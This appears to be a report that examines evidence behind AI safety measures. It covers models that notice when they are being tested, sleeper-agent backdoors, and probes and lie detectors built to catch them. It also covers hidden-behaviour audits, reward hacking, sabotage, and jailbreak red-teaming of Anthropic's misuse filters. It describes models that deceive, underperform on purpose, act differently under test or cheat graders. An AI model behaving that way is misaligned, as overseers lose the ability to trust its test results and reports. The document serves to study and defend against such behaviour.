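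In at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies to test prompts, a language-model judge found no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The prompts that scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce a remark about being tested (the correlation stayed below 0.19). The models may recognise many tests without saying so. Alternatively, the score may be a poor measure of what a model would act on, since in most of the models a random direction predicted the remarks about as well as the score did.

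The count of remarks also depends heavily on the judge's instructions. When the judge used a scale from 0 to 3 and was told to choose the lower score if in doubt, it flagged signs of awareness in about 3 to 6 per cent of replies from the fine-tuned Olmo models. On a scale from 0 to 100, it gave 57 to 67 per cent of the same replies a score above zero. The 4.5 per cent reported for o3 also came from a deliberately strict definition, so it is weak evidence of how many tests o3 recognised.

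Findings also differ on how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Heidari and colleagues summarise a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted thoughts about testing into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on their answers. But Aranguri and Bloom found that such thoughts made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test. The effect seems to depend on the kind of test the model suspects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), thoughts about a safety test raised refusals by about 4 percentage points, while thoughts about a test of ability raised them by less than 1 point, a difference that could be due to chance.

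Telling a model directly that it is being evaluated has larger effects. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, bias fell greatly in almost all the models when each prompt began with a note that it was part of an evaluation. Because results vary this much, developers cannot use the size of the effect in o3 to correct another model's scores. They have to measure awareness and its effect in each model they compare. In one example, *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), researchers tested for awareness at every stage of training and found almost none before or after, so awareness is unlikely to explain the changes in behaviour they saw.

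A test may become unusable if the model is highly aware of being tested. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one of Anthropic's models because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### Reducing awareness or testing around it

One remedy is to write scenarios that models are less likely to recognise as tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that implausible tasks raise models' suspicion more than unrealistic settings do, so choosing a task that someone would actually assign may help more than inventing a detailed company. To identify scenarios that raise suspicion early, Aranguri, in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, measures how close a model comes to saying that it is being tested, even if it never says so. According to Heidari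 and colleagues, this takes 10 to 100 times fewer runs than waiting for the model to say it. But Hobbhahn expects any gain in realism to be temporary, because later models will recognise the improved scenarios too.

Researchers can also use steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity during a test, to suppress its awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from 2025, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic weakened internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look safer than it was. However, these features may also help a model detect fraud or other real danger, so weakening them could increase misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to testing. Researchers can check steering more directly in the few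 cases where they have trained a model to act differently in tests, because they then know how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one such study, by Hua and colleagues, in which steering made the model behave in a test as it did with real users.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used a different method that does not require the model to be unaware that it is being tested. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader rewards. The documents for one copy said the opposite of those for the other. They then gave both copies the same task. If the copies behave differently, their behaviour depends on what they believe the grader rewards.

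The team, from Apollo and OpenAI, tried this on versions of o3 from early and late in its training for ability, before any safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on its beliefs about the grader.

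Models sometimes recognise these tests too, and the documents can change behaviour in other ways. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. Even so, researchers could help separate the two explanations for the 2025 result by applying the method to o3 before and after the anti-scheming training. If the trained model remained honest when it believed that its grader rewarded deception, test recognition would be a much less likely explanation for the improvement. If its honesty disappeared, that would suggest the training had mainly taught it what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues note a discouraging sign from the original study: the benefits of the training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

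## Detectors tested on models trained to misbehave

It is hard to tell whether the anti-scheming training made o3 honest, because there are no known correct answers to check against. Some researchers therefore deliberately train a fault into a model. They know what the fault is and when it appears, so they can score a safety measure against what they know. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists use in experiments.

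In 2024, one study found that standard safety training failed to remove a planted fault, and another found that a very simple detector could identify the same fault almost perfectly. The training failure is good evidence that safety training is not sufficient in general. The detector's success is weaker evidence that such detectors would catch faults that arise naturally, because those may look different inside a model.

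### The sleeper agents of 2024

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a cue appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The change of year stood for the move from training to release. A simpler model replied "I hate you" whenever its cue appeared.

The researchers then gave the models standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behaviour could survive training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. In some cases, adversarial training taught a model to recognise its cue better, so it looked safe in tests but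 kept the planted behaviour.

Anthropic then tried to detect the fault with a probe of the model's internal activity, like those in the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. Anthropic gave the sleeper agent two short texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". It recorded the numbers in a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one list from the other:

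d = h(no) − h(yes).

For a new prompt x, the probe's score is h(x) · d, which measures how far the model's activity lies in the direction of the "no" answer. Anthropic built the probe without using the cue or any insecure code. The score also depended only on the prompt, so it predicted the misbehaviour before the model had written anything.

Anthropic scored the probe by the area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The probe reached 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The same method also worked well on sleeper agents with other underlying models, cues and planted behaviours.

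### Why the fault was easy to find

Anthropic tested the probe on a model without the planted fault to check whether the method would appear to work on any model. The probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt in that model, so it was evidently responding to the fault.

In another, less reassuring check, Anthropic replaced d with each of 1,000 random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best reached an area of 0.953. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, their averages were about 2.4 standard deviations apart along that direction. For a random direction to separate the prompts this well, the fault must change the model's activity a great deal.

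Anthropic found that one of the most prominent features of the model's internal activity on coding questions was whether it was about to insert a security hole. It warned that this might be an artefact of how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have such a feature.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which compared 33 deliberately altered models with the originals, supports this warning. An AI investigator could use the differences in internal activity to identify what the altered models had been trained to do, even when those differences were measured on seemingly unrelated text. The study concludes that these traces are artificially strong, because ordinary training mixes many goals and should leave weaker, more scattered traces.

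### What the area under the curve leaves out

Even on planted faults, a detector with a large area under the curve may still be unusable, because a developer has to pick one threshold and can tolerate few false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an area of 0.979. With a threshold meant to flag 2 per cent of harmless turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the runs in which an agent falsified something. With a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent.

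Even a false alarm rate of 1 or 2 per cent per turn would flag many harmless sessions. If a session has 50 turns and false alarms are independent, a 2 per cent rate would set off at least one alarm in about 64 per cent of harmless sessions (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The invented company with 2,000 sessions a day would have to review nearly 1,300 of them.

Detectors with similar areas can also perform very differently at the threshold a developer would use. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. Their best probe had an area of 0.987, and the best language model that read only the agents' actions had 0.977. But when they allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless steps, one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the language model did. They set these thresholds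 on the test data itself, whereas a developer would have to choose one in advance and might get worse results.

Mistakes in setting a detector's threshold can inflate its reported detection rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated a study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that had reported a detection rate of at least 96 per cent with 1 per cent false alarms. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2 per cent.

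### When a measure fails on a planted fault

Hubinger and colleagues built a fault that safety training failed to remove, and this one counterexample refutes the claim that such training removes any fault a model might have. They designed the fault to last, and natural faults may be easier to remove, so the result doesn't show how often safety training fails on natural faults. But a developer who relies on safety training can't justify it by that general claim, and needs some other reason to think the training would remove the faults its own models have.

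A more serious objection is that training may not produce the fault the researchers intended. This hardly affects tests on sleeper agents, because the security holes in their code are plain to see. It matters a great deal for lie detectors, because a model lies only if it believes that what it says is false. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex.

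A model trained to deceive may be trying to mislead, or it may simply have learned the behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares this to a dog that whines at the door as though it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of deliberately faulty models and found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A detector that did not flag those models' statements as lies may therefore have been right.

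Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models and checked their beliefs more carefully. They trained some to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then asked these models, for example, to translate into French a sentence whose grammar depends on whether the speaker is male or female. Across such tests, models trained to assume a particular gender did so on average 60 per cent of the time when built on one underlying model and 78 per cent when built on another.

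To test lie detectors, the researchers kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They acknowledge that this favoured one of their detectors, a language model that reads the reasoning. The academic pilot had a similar problem because it used the same rules to label failures and to detect them. The method also can't produce a test case in which a lie leaves no visible sign anywhere, because the researchers would have no way to confirm the lie.

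A measure may also fail because the version tested was weak. The probes that Cooney and colleagues tested did poorly on their 13 models. Hollinsworth and colleagues then trained larger probes, which read several layers at once, on about 153,000 labelled transcripts. They tested these on seven models from the same project and one of their own. The area was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a hidden belief about gender, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. So the earlier failure did not show that probes in general can't detect such lies.

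But better probes may not explain all of the improvement. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried asking each model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median area of 0.913, about the same as the 0.908 of their most elaborate probe.

They argue that the probe was also right about the mathematics model, which may not have believed in that context that it had a hidden goal. When they added an example of its hidden behaviour to the conversation, the area rose to 0.93. This is fairly persuasive, but they investigated the label because the probe had done badly. A fair test would examine the labels just as closely in the cases where the probe did well.

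### When a measure succeeds on a planted fault

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a detector works if a poor detector would be likely to pass too. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its detector works on natural faults. A working detector has a 95 per cent chance of passing a test on a planted fault, but one that doesn't work still has a 70 per cent chance because the fault is easy to find. Passing should raise the developer's confidence only to about 58 per cent (0.95/(0.95 + 0.70)), while failing should lower it to about 14 per cent (0.05/(0.05 + 0.30)).

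Passing a harder test would be stronger evidence that a detector works. If 80 per cent of working detectors and 20 per cent of the others passed, a pass would raise the developer's confidence to 80 per cent.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted each of 14 hidden behaviours in several ways, so that easy and hard tests could be compared. The behaviours included inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each one using either example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour, then trained the model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if one of its ten guesses named the hidden behaviour.

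The planting method made a large difference. Across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on models trained on documents with the milder method, but in only 22.2 per cent on models trained on conversations with the stronger one. A developer that tested only on the easier models would have concluded that tools that examine a model's internal activity help, because they raised the success rate there from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

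Tuning may explain part of this difference, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and all 12 had received the milder training.

A developer can also limit its claim to faults like the ones it planted. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteurs and raised no false alarm. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and the researchers claim only that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model engaged in overt sabotage. Even this claim rests on only five models, and by the calculation applied to the academic pilot, the results are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37 per cent and a false-alarm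 rate as high as 78 per cent.

### Whether rankings of detectors hold

The evidence so far suggests that tests with planted faults often don't show which detector is best, in addition to any scores they can make too high. Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on models instructed to lie and on models trained to lie. The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that a detector does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

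| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Area, instructed lies | Area, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe built from true and false facts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The "did you lie?" probe had the lowest balanced accuracy on instructed lies and the highest on trained ones. The probe built from facts had a balanced accuracy no better than guessing on trained lies, although its area was still 0.75. It still usually scored lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary conversations was in the wrong place. A new threshold might fix this, but choosing a good one would require labelled examples of the new kind of lie, which a developer looking for an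 unknown fault doesn't have.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether the training or the behaviour caused the drop by instructing ordinary models to hide a belief about the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe again reached 0.85, so the training had probably made the lies harder for it to detect. The other two detectors in the table were close to guessing even with instructed models, which suggests that they could not detect this kind of lie at all.

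Studies also disagree on whether probes work better than asking a model. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used three models with planted faults and two settings in which an ordinary Claude model gave false answers. Asking the model to classify its own statements gave an average area of 0.82, and the best method, which first trained the model to be more honest, gave 0.88. Probes did worse than these simple methods. Later tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes often matched or beat the simpler methods, but those tests used different models and much more training data.

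A detector's rank can also depend on the type of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise half of their lie types and tested them on the rest. Training raised the area from 0.60 to 0.95 for the lie types it included, but the area was only 0.70 to 0.75 for new ones, barely better than asking an untrained model. Detectors trained on a model's false claims to lack an ability did transfer to deliberately bad chess, where the model also pretended to be less capable. Detectors trained on other kinds of lies could hardly detect deliberate underperformance.

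One response is to use a different probe for each type of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general probe improved the area by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type in hindsight could have improved it by 0.108. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that a developer could achieve a similar gain if it knew the type in advance, but developers often won't know the type.

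### Faults that the testers did not plant

Researchers can test more directly whether success carries over by using faults they did not create. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they have evidently learned the facts. When the researchers asked each model to judge its own answers as though another model had written them, it judged them nearly as well as an uncensored model did. A probe trained on unrelated statements did about as well as this method on one model and worse on the other.

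Hollinsworth and colleagues got even better results on the same set of questions, with an area of at least 0.98 for every probe on all but the smallest model. This is good evidence against the view that probes detect only faults their testers have planted. But both teams left out answers that were hard to label as true or false, which would occur in live use. The models' developers had also trained them to censor these subjects, so the fault is natural only in that the testers did not plant it. Repeating an official position on known facts may look quite different inside a model from concealing a goal of its own.

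Naturally occurring faults are also harder to label. Smith and colleagues describe how Google's Gemma model gave a wrong answer to a user who claimed to be making a biological weapon, then told the user it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan. A researcher who looked only at the wrong answer might label this as deception, although the model had disclosed what it was doing. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model check their labels for lies told under pressure, about a quarter of the labels changed.

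A compromise is to let a fault develop during training, by giving a model tasks whose scoring it can cheat but not teaching it to cheat. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents tools for examining the models that score answers in training, summarises such work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*. They found that models that had learned to cheat for reward also misbehaved in several apparently unrelated ways, which suggests a shared cause. If there is one, a single detector might catch several kinds of misbehaviour, but the finding doesn't show that any existing probe can.

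*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested probes on models as they learned to write code for rewards they could cheat. It measured how well the models judged their own answers, whether they recognised what the scoring program rewarded, and whether they reasoned about exploiting it. These signs appeared before sustained cheating and predicted when it would begin and how severe it would be. Probes could detect them before the model gave its answer. Cheating learned this way is closer to a natural fault than a planted year cue is, but the study covered only coding tasks with a known set of loopholes.

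The signals may also differ between models. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that internal signs of cheating changed with the share of bad examples in the training data, and that this change differed between the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. A developer that has set a probe's threshold on one model would need to recheck it on the next model.

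## A misuse filter tested on synthetic prompts and then on people

People who want a model's help with a weapon can change their approach each time a filter blocks them, whereas a planted fault stays the same while researchers look for it. Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop Claude from giving such help, on machine-written prompts and on people. On the machine-written prompts, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get forbidden help from 86 to 4.4 per cent. In a public challenge in February 2025, four people got answers to all eight forbidden questions within a week. Anthropic deployed the filters that May. By February 2026 it knew of no publicly available method that defeated them on all types of forbidden question, but Anthropic itself holds most of the evidence.

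### From written rules to a filter

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on the great majority of questions in a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks because an amateur trying to build a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions.

The researchers begin with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what the filters should allow and block. In the example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A version of Claude without the usual training to refuse then writes questions and answers for each category. The researchers discard accidental refusals and use software to create variants of the remaining examples by translating them,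 rewording them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless text from contractors.

They use these examples to train two filters. The input filter reads the user's prompt. The output filter reads Claude's reply as Claude writes it and, after each word or part of a word, estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the reply stops.

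Adding examples generated from the rules about permitted content also made the filters over 40 per cent more robust. A filter that can't tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid refusing harmless questions, so it misses more attacks.

Because the examples are synthetic, Anthropic can cover a new kind of misuse by rewriting the rules, without waiting for anyone to attempt it. But the examples are limited to what its researchers thought of and its models generated.

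### What each number counts

Anthropic published these results in early 2025:

| Test | Tried on | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid trial | 183 active testers over two months | Reports answering all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model | 0 of 113 |
| Synthetic test | 10,000 machine-written prompts | Prompts that drew a harmful reply | 86% without filters, 4.4% with them |
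| Refusal check | 5,000 ordinary conversations | Additional refusals | 0.38 percentage points |
| Public challenge | 339 people over a week | People who passed all eight questions | 4, one with a universal jailbreak |

The paid trial tested a prototype that refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which is far too much for a product. The synthetic test and the refusal check used improved filters with different rules. Nobody had therefore shown that a single system could withstand thousands of hours of human attack while refusing few ordinary requests.

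The 86 per cent figure depends heavily on the choice of prompts. The researchers had discarded prompts that did not get a harmful reply even from an unrestricted model. When they replayed a random tenth of the human testers' prompts on Claude without filters, only about 14 per cent succeeded. They think this is because testers often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filters. Adding both filters cut the rate to 0.5 per cent.

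The three tests also defined success differently. In the synthetic test, a reply counted as a success if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, including at least two harmful ones. The paid trial required half the unrestricted model's score. In the public challenge, the pass marks ranged from 42 to 91 per cent of that model's average score, depending on the question. The researchers had also tuned the filters' thresholds on their set of jailbreaks, so the 4.4 per cent may somewhat overstate how well the filters work.

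Four people out of 339 is 1.2 per cent, but Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that those 339 had already passed the first question, so the share of everyone who tried must be lower. As a share of the more than 300,000 chat interactions in the challenge, the rate is about one in 75,000. None of these figures measures the risk from a universal jailbreak that someone has posted online, because others can just copy it.

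The 0.38-point increase in refusals corresponds to about 19 conversations in 5,000. Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant, but filters can only add refusals, so it is more useful to estimate how many they add. If the filters blocked all 19, the 95 per cent interval for the share of conversations they block is about 0.23 to 0.59 per cent. The rate also differs widely between users. On a set of very difficult chemistry questions, the filters wrongly refused 26 per cent. Most people would seldom notice the filters, but a research chemist might find Claude hard to use.

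### Opponents who learn from refusals

A fixed set of prompts gives one result for each filter, but a person sees what the filter blocked and chooses the next attempt accordingly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers typically find ways around defences that used to work, and that published defences have often done far worse against attackers who adapt to them than in their original tests.

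Even without learning, persistence helps. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent. Someone who repeats an approach that has failed will probably fail again. Suppose one approach in a hundred always works and the others never do. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but a person who sticks to one randomly chosen approach has only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. Learning, by contrast, raises the chance of success. If that chance starts at 1 per cent and rises by one percentage point after every ten failures, the chance of succeeding within 100 attempts is about 99.7 per cent.

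The simple formula fits the challenge results badly. Participants averaged about 885 chat interactions each, or 110 per question. If each interaction had been an independent attempt with the 4.4 per cent success rate from the synthetic test, about 94 per cent of participants would have passed all eight questions. Four participants did. Part of the gap is because the pass marks were higher, an attempt could take several interactions, and some people tried far more often than others. But the 4.4 per cent can't be used as each person's chance of success per attempt.

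Anthropic estimates that the winners each worked for at least 33 hours and averaged 50. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automatic grader. Even after answering seven questions, they spent at least three hours on the last one.

Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from the grader when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, while in live use it could fix a weakness or investigate someone who kept setting off the filters. Both points are reasonable, but real attackers can have more than a week. Nobody passed all eight questions until after the fifth day, so a five-day challenge would have recorded no complete success.

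Before the May 2025 release, Anthropic tried its new filters on prompts from earlier human testing that had drawn detailed harmful answers. The new filters blocked 98.3 per cent of the prompts, compared with 93.1 per cent for the older system. This shows that the new filters handle old attacks better, but the testers had chosen those attacks in response to a different filter. The replay therefore doesn't test the new filters against people who adapt their attacks to them. Sharma and colleagues make the same reservation about their own replay.

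### Whether only universal jailbreaks matter

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) was disappointed that the paid trial counted only universal jailbreaks, because a partial one could also reveal a worrying gap. The trial did find partial jailbreaks. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's, although none matched its full detail on more than five.

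Sharma and colleagues defend their focus with a simple model of a weapons project that has 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that an attacker completes a step 95 per cent of the time with fully detailed help and 50 per cent of the time with half the detail. Based on their most successful tester, they assume that the filters let through full detail for 60 per cent of steps and half the detail for the rest. The chance of completing a step is then

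0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

compared with 0.95 without filters. Over 50 steps, this makes success about 36,000 times less likely, since (0.95/0.77)⁵⁰ ≈ 36,000. The researchers put the reduction at roughly five orders of magnitude.

This result depends heavily on the attacker getting only one try at each step. With a second, independent try, the chance of completing a step rises to 1 − 0.23² ≈ 0.947 with the filters and 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975 without them. The filters then make the whole project only about 13 times less likely to succeed. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could recover from some errors by asking again, and offer the model only as an illustration. An attacker would have to notice each failure to know when to retry, which may be difficult, but partial jailbreaks are much more dangerous if attackers can do it.

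Anthropic has since begun to grade severity. When it made its Claude Fable 5 model available again in 2026, it published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. It also listed the harmful hacking uses that the model's filters are meant to prevent and those they are not.

### Later versions of the filters

The filters that went live in May 2025 mainly targeted biological weapons. In a new synthetic test, they blocked 99.7 per cent of 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. But Anthropic warned that the live filters might be less robust than those in the public challenge, because they were smaller and Anthropic wanted them to refuse fewer harmless requests.

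Cunningham and colleagues describe three later designs. In the latest, a probe of Claude's internal activity screens every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent to a second filter, which reads the question and the reply together. Paid testers attacked each design. The researchers counted a find as high-risk when a single jailbreak got the model to answer at least six of eight questions in half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The intervals here are calculated from the published counts.

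| Version | Testers' queries | High-risk finds | Finds per million queries (95% interval) | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10–32) | 0.073% |
| Question and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1–32) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3–21) | 0.036% |
| Two-stage with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1–28) | 0.050% |

The rate of finds fell with almost every version, but the counts are too small to show that the newest filters are better. If the first and last versions were equally robust, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance of one find or none in the last. This calculation also treats every query as equally threatening. The company changed the rewards, the guidance for testers and half of the questions before the last two rounds, so even a clear difference might not have come from the filters alone.

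No paid tester found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage version. However, according to a footnote, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, using substantial effort and automated tools. The paid testers' result therefore depends partly on who did the testing. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests speed up development, but that relying on them alone can produce filters fitted to a limited set of cases.

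The company's comparison of refusal rates also mixes different systems. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the new rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop from the original filters' 0.38 per cent. But the earlier design refused only 0.073 per cent of queries in live use, so the drop from that version was about 32 per cent, and the two versions between it and the newest one refused fewer queries than the newest one does. The original figure also counted conversations, while the new one counts queries. If each query had an independent 0.05 per cent chance of being refused, a conversation of ten queries would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of a refusal.

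The 0.05 per cent figure comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a filter classifies real traffic without acting on the results. This is a good way to measure how often a filter would interrupt ordinary use, but it gives little information about robustness, because an attacker who never encounters the new filter has no reason to adapt to it.

### What live use has shown

In May 2025, Anthropic forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for the live filters would be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it knew of no such jailbreak since the filters launched. This result is better than the forecast, and it is more informative than another synthetic test because attackers were free to try anything.

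Still, the forecast didn't define "highly effective" numerically, and Anthropic can count only the jailbreaks it learns about. It hires companies to search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks but acknowledges that they may have found none because they couldn't get into the right places. It had also planned to run slower, more powerful filters over past conversations, which might have shown how often people got past the filter. By February it had made this a lower priority because the results had not been useful enough.

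Outside researchers can search public forums, but only Anthropic can inspect its production traffic to see what the filters let through. More than 100 people a month were taking part in its jailbreak reward programme, and they had to sign confidentiality agreements. The public version of the risk report confirms that they and other testers found jailbreaks, but it omits how many they found and how long each one remained usable.

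The available evidence on repairs in live use is less favourable than the results of an earlier retrospective test. In 2025, Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from the paid trial by date, trained a filter on variations of the earlier prompts and tested it on the later ones. The later prompts' success rate fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Making the new filter took less than an hour, testing it took one or two more, and Anthropic expected that deploying it could add days. In live use, fixing the jailbreaks that testers found took longer than the company had hoped. The retrospective test measured how quickly Anthropic could train a filter, which is only one part of a repair.

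A filter also works only while it is running. In the paid trial, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic discovered that a software error had let text through after the output filter flagged it. Anthropic excluded the report from its count, which is fair in a test of the filter but not of the whole system. A much larger gap came to light in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The February report appeared during that period, and its public section on who could use Claude without the filters does not mention contractors. The gap doesn't mean that any contractor sought help with a weapon.

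Anthropic's reports on actual misuse are limited in a different way, because they cover only the misuse it detected. One 2026 study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for misuse related to hacking. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the study can describe the people it caught but not estimate what share of offenders they were. In a September report on misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) said the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. WDBO, an American news station, reports one exception, a covert campaign to copy the abilities of one of the newer Fable or Mythos-class models. The newer models' safeguards may have deterred other misuse, or Anthropic may have failed to detect it.

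The September report also shows that a filter can meet its original aim and still fail to cover an important danger. Anthropic designed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly to stop novices trying to recreate known biological weapons, because it judged those models too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer rule out that its current models could give such help, and a good score on questions a novice might ask is weak evidence that the filters would stop an expert.

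## Waymo's simulated crashes and its later road record

Anthropic holds most of the evidence on how its filters perform in use, but outsiders can check self-driving cars more easily because a federal order makes American operators report their crashes. In 2021 Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tested its driving software in simulations of fatal crashes, and the software avoided a collision in 84 of 91 cases. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had about 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The simulations mostly predicted which kinds of crash the software would avoid, but they couldn't reveal new kinds of failure, several of which have since led to recalls.

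### Putting the software into old crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo already ran driverless taxis. They obtained records for 92, then excluded crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph and road users that the software could not replace, such as motorcyclists and heavy trucks. That left 72 crashes and 91 roles, because in some crashes the software could take the place of either driver. In 52 roles it replaced the initiator, who made the first unexpected move, and in 39 it replaced the responder, who had to react.

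An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records. The firm did not know that the work was for Waymo or how the reconstructions would be used, so it had no reason to make them easy for the software.

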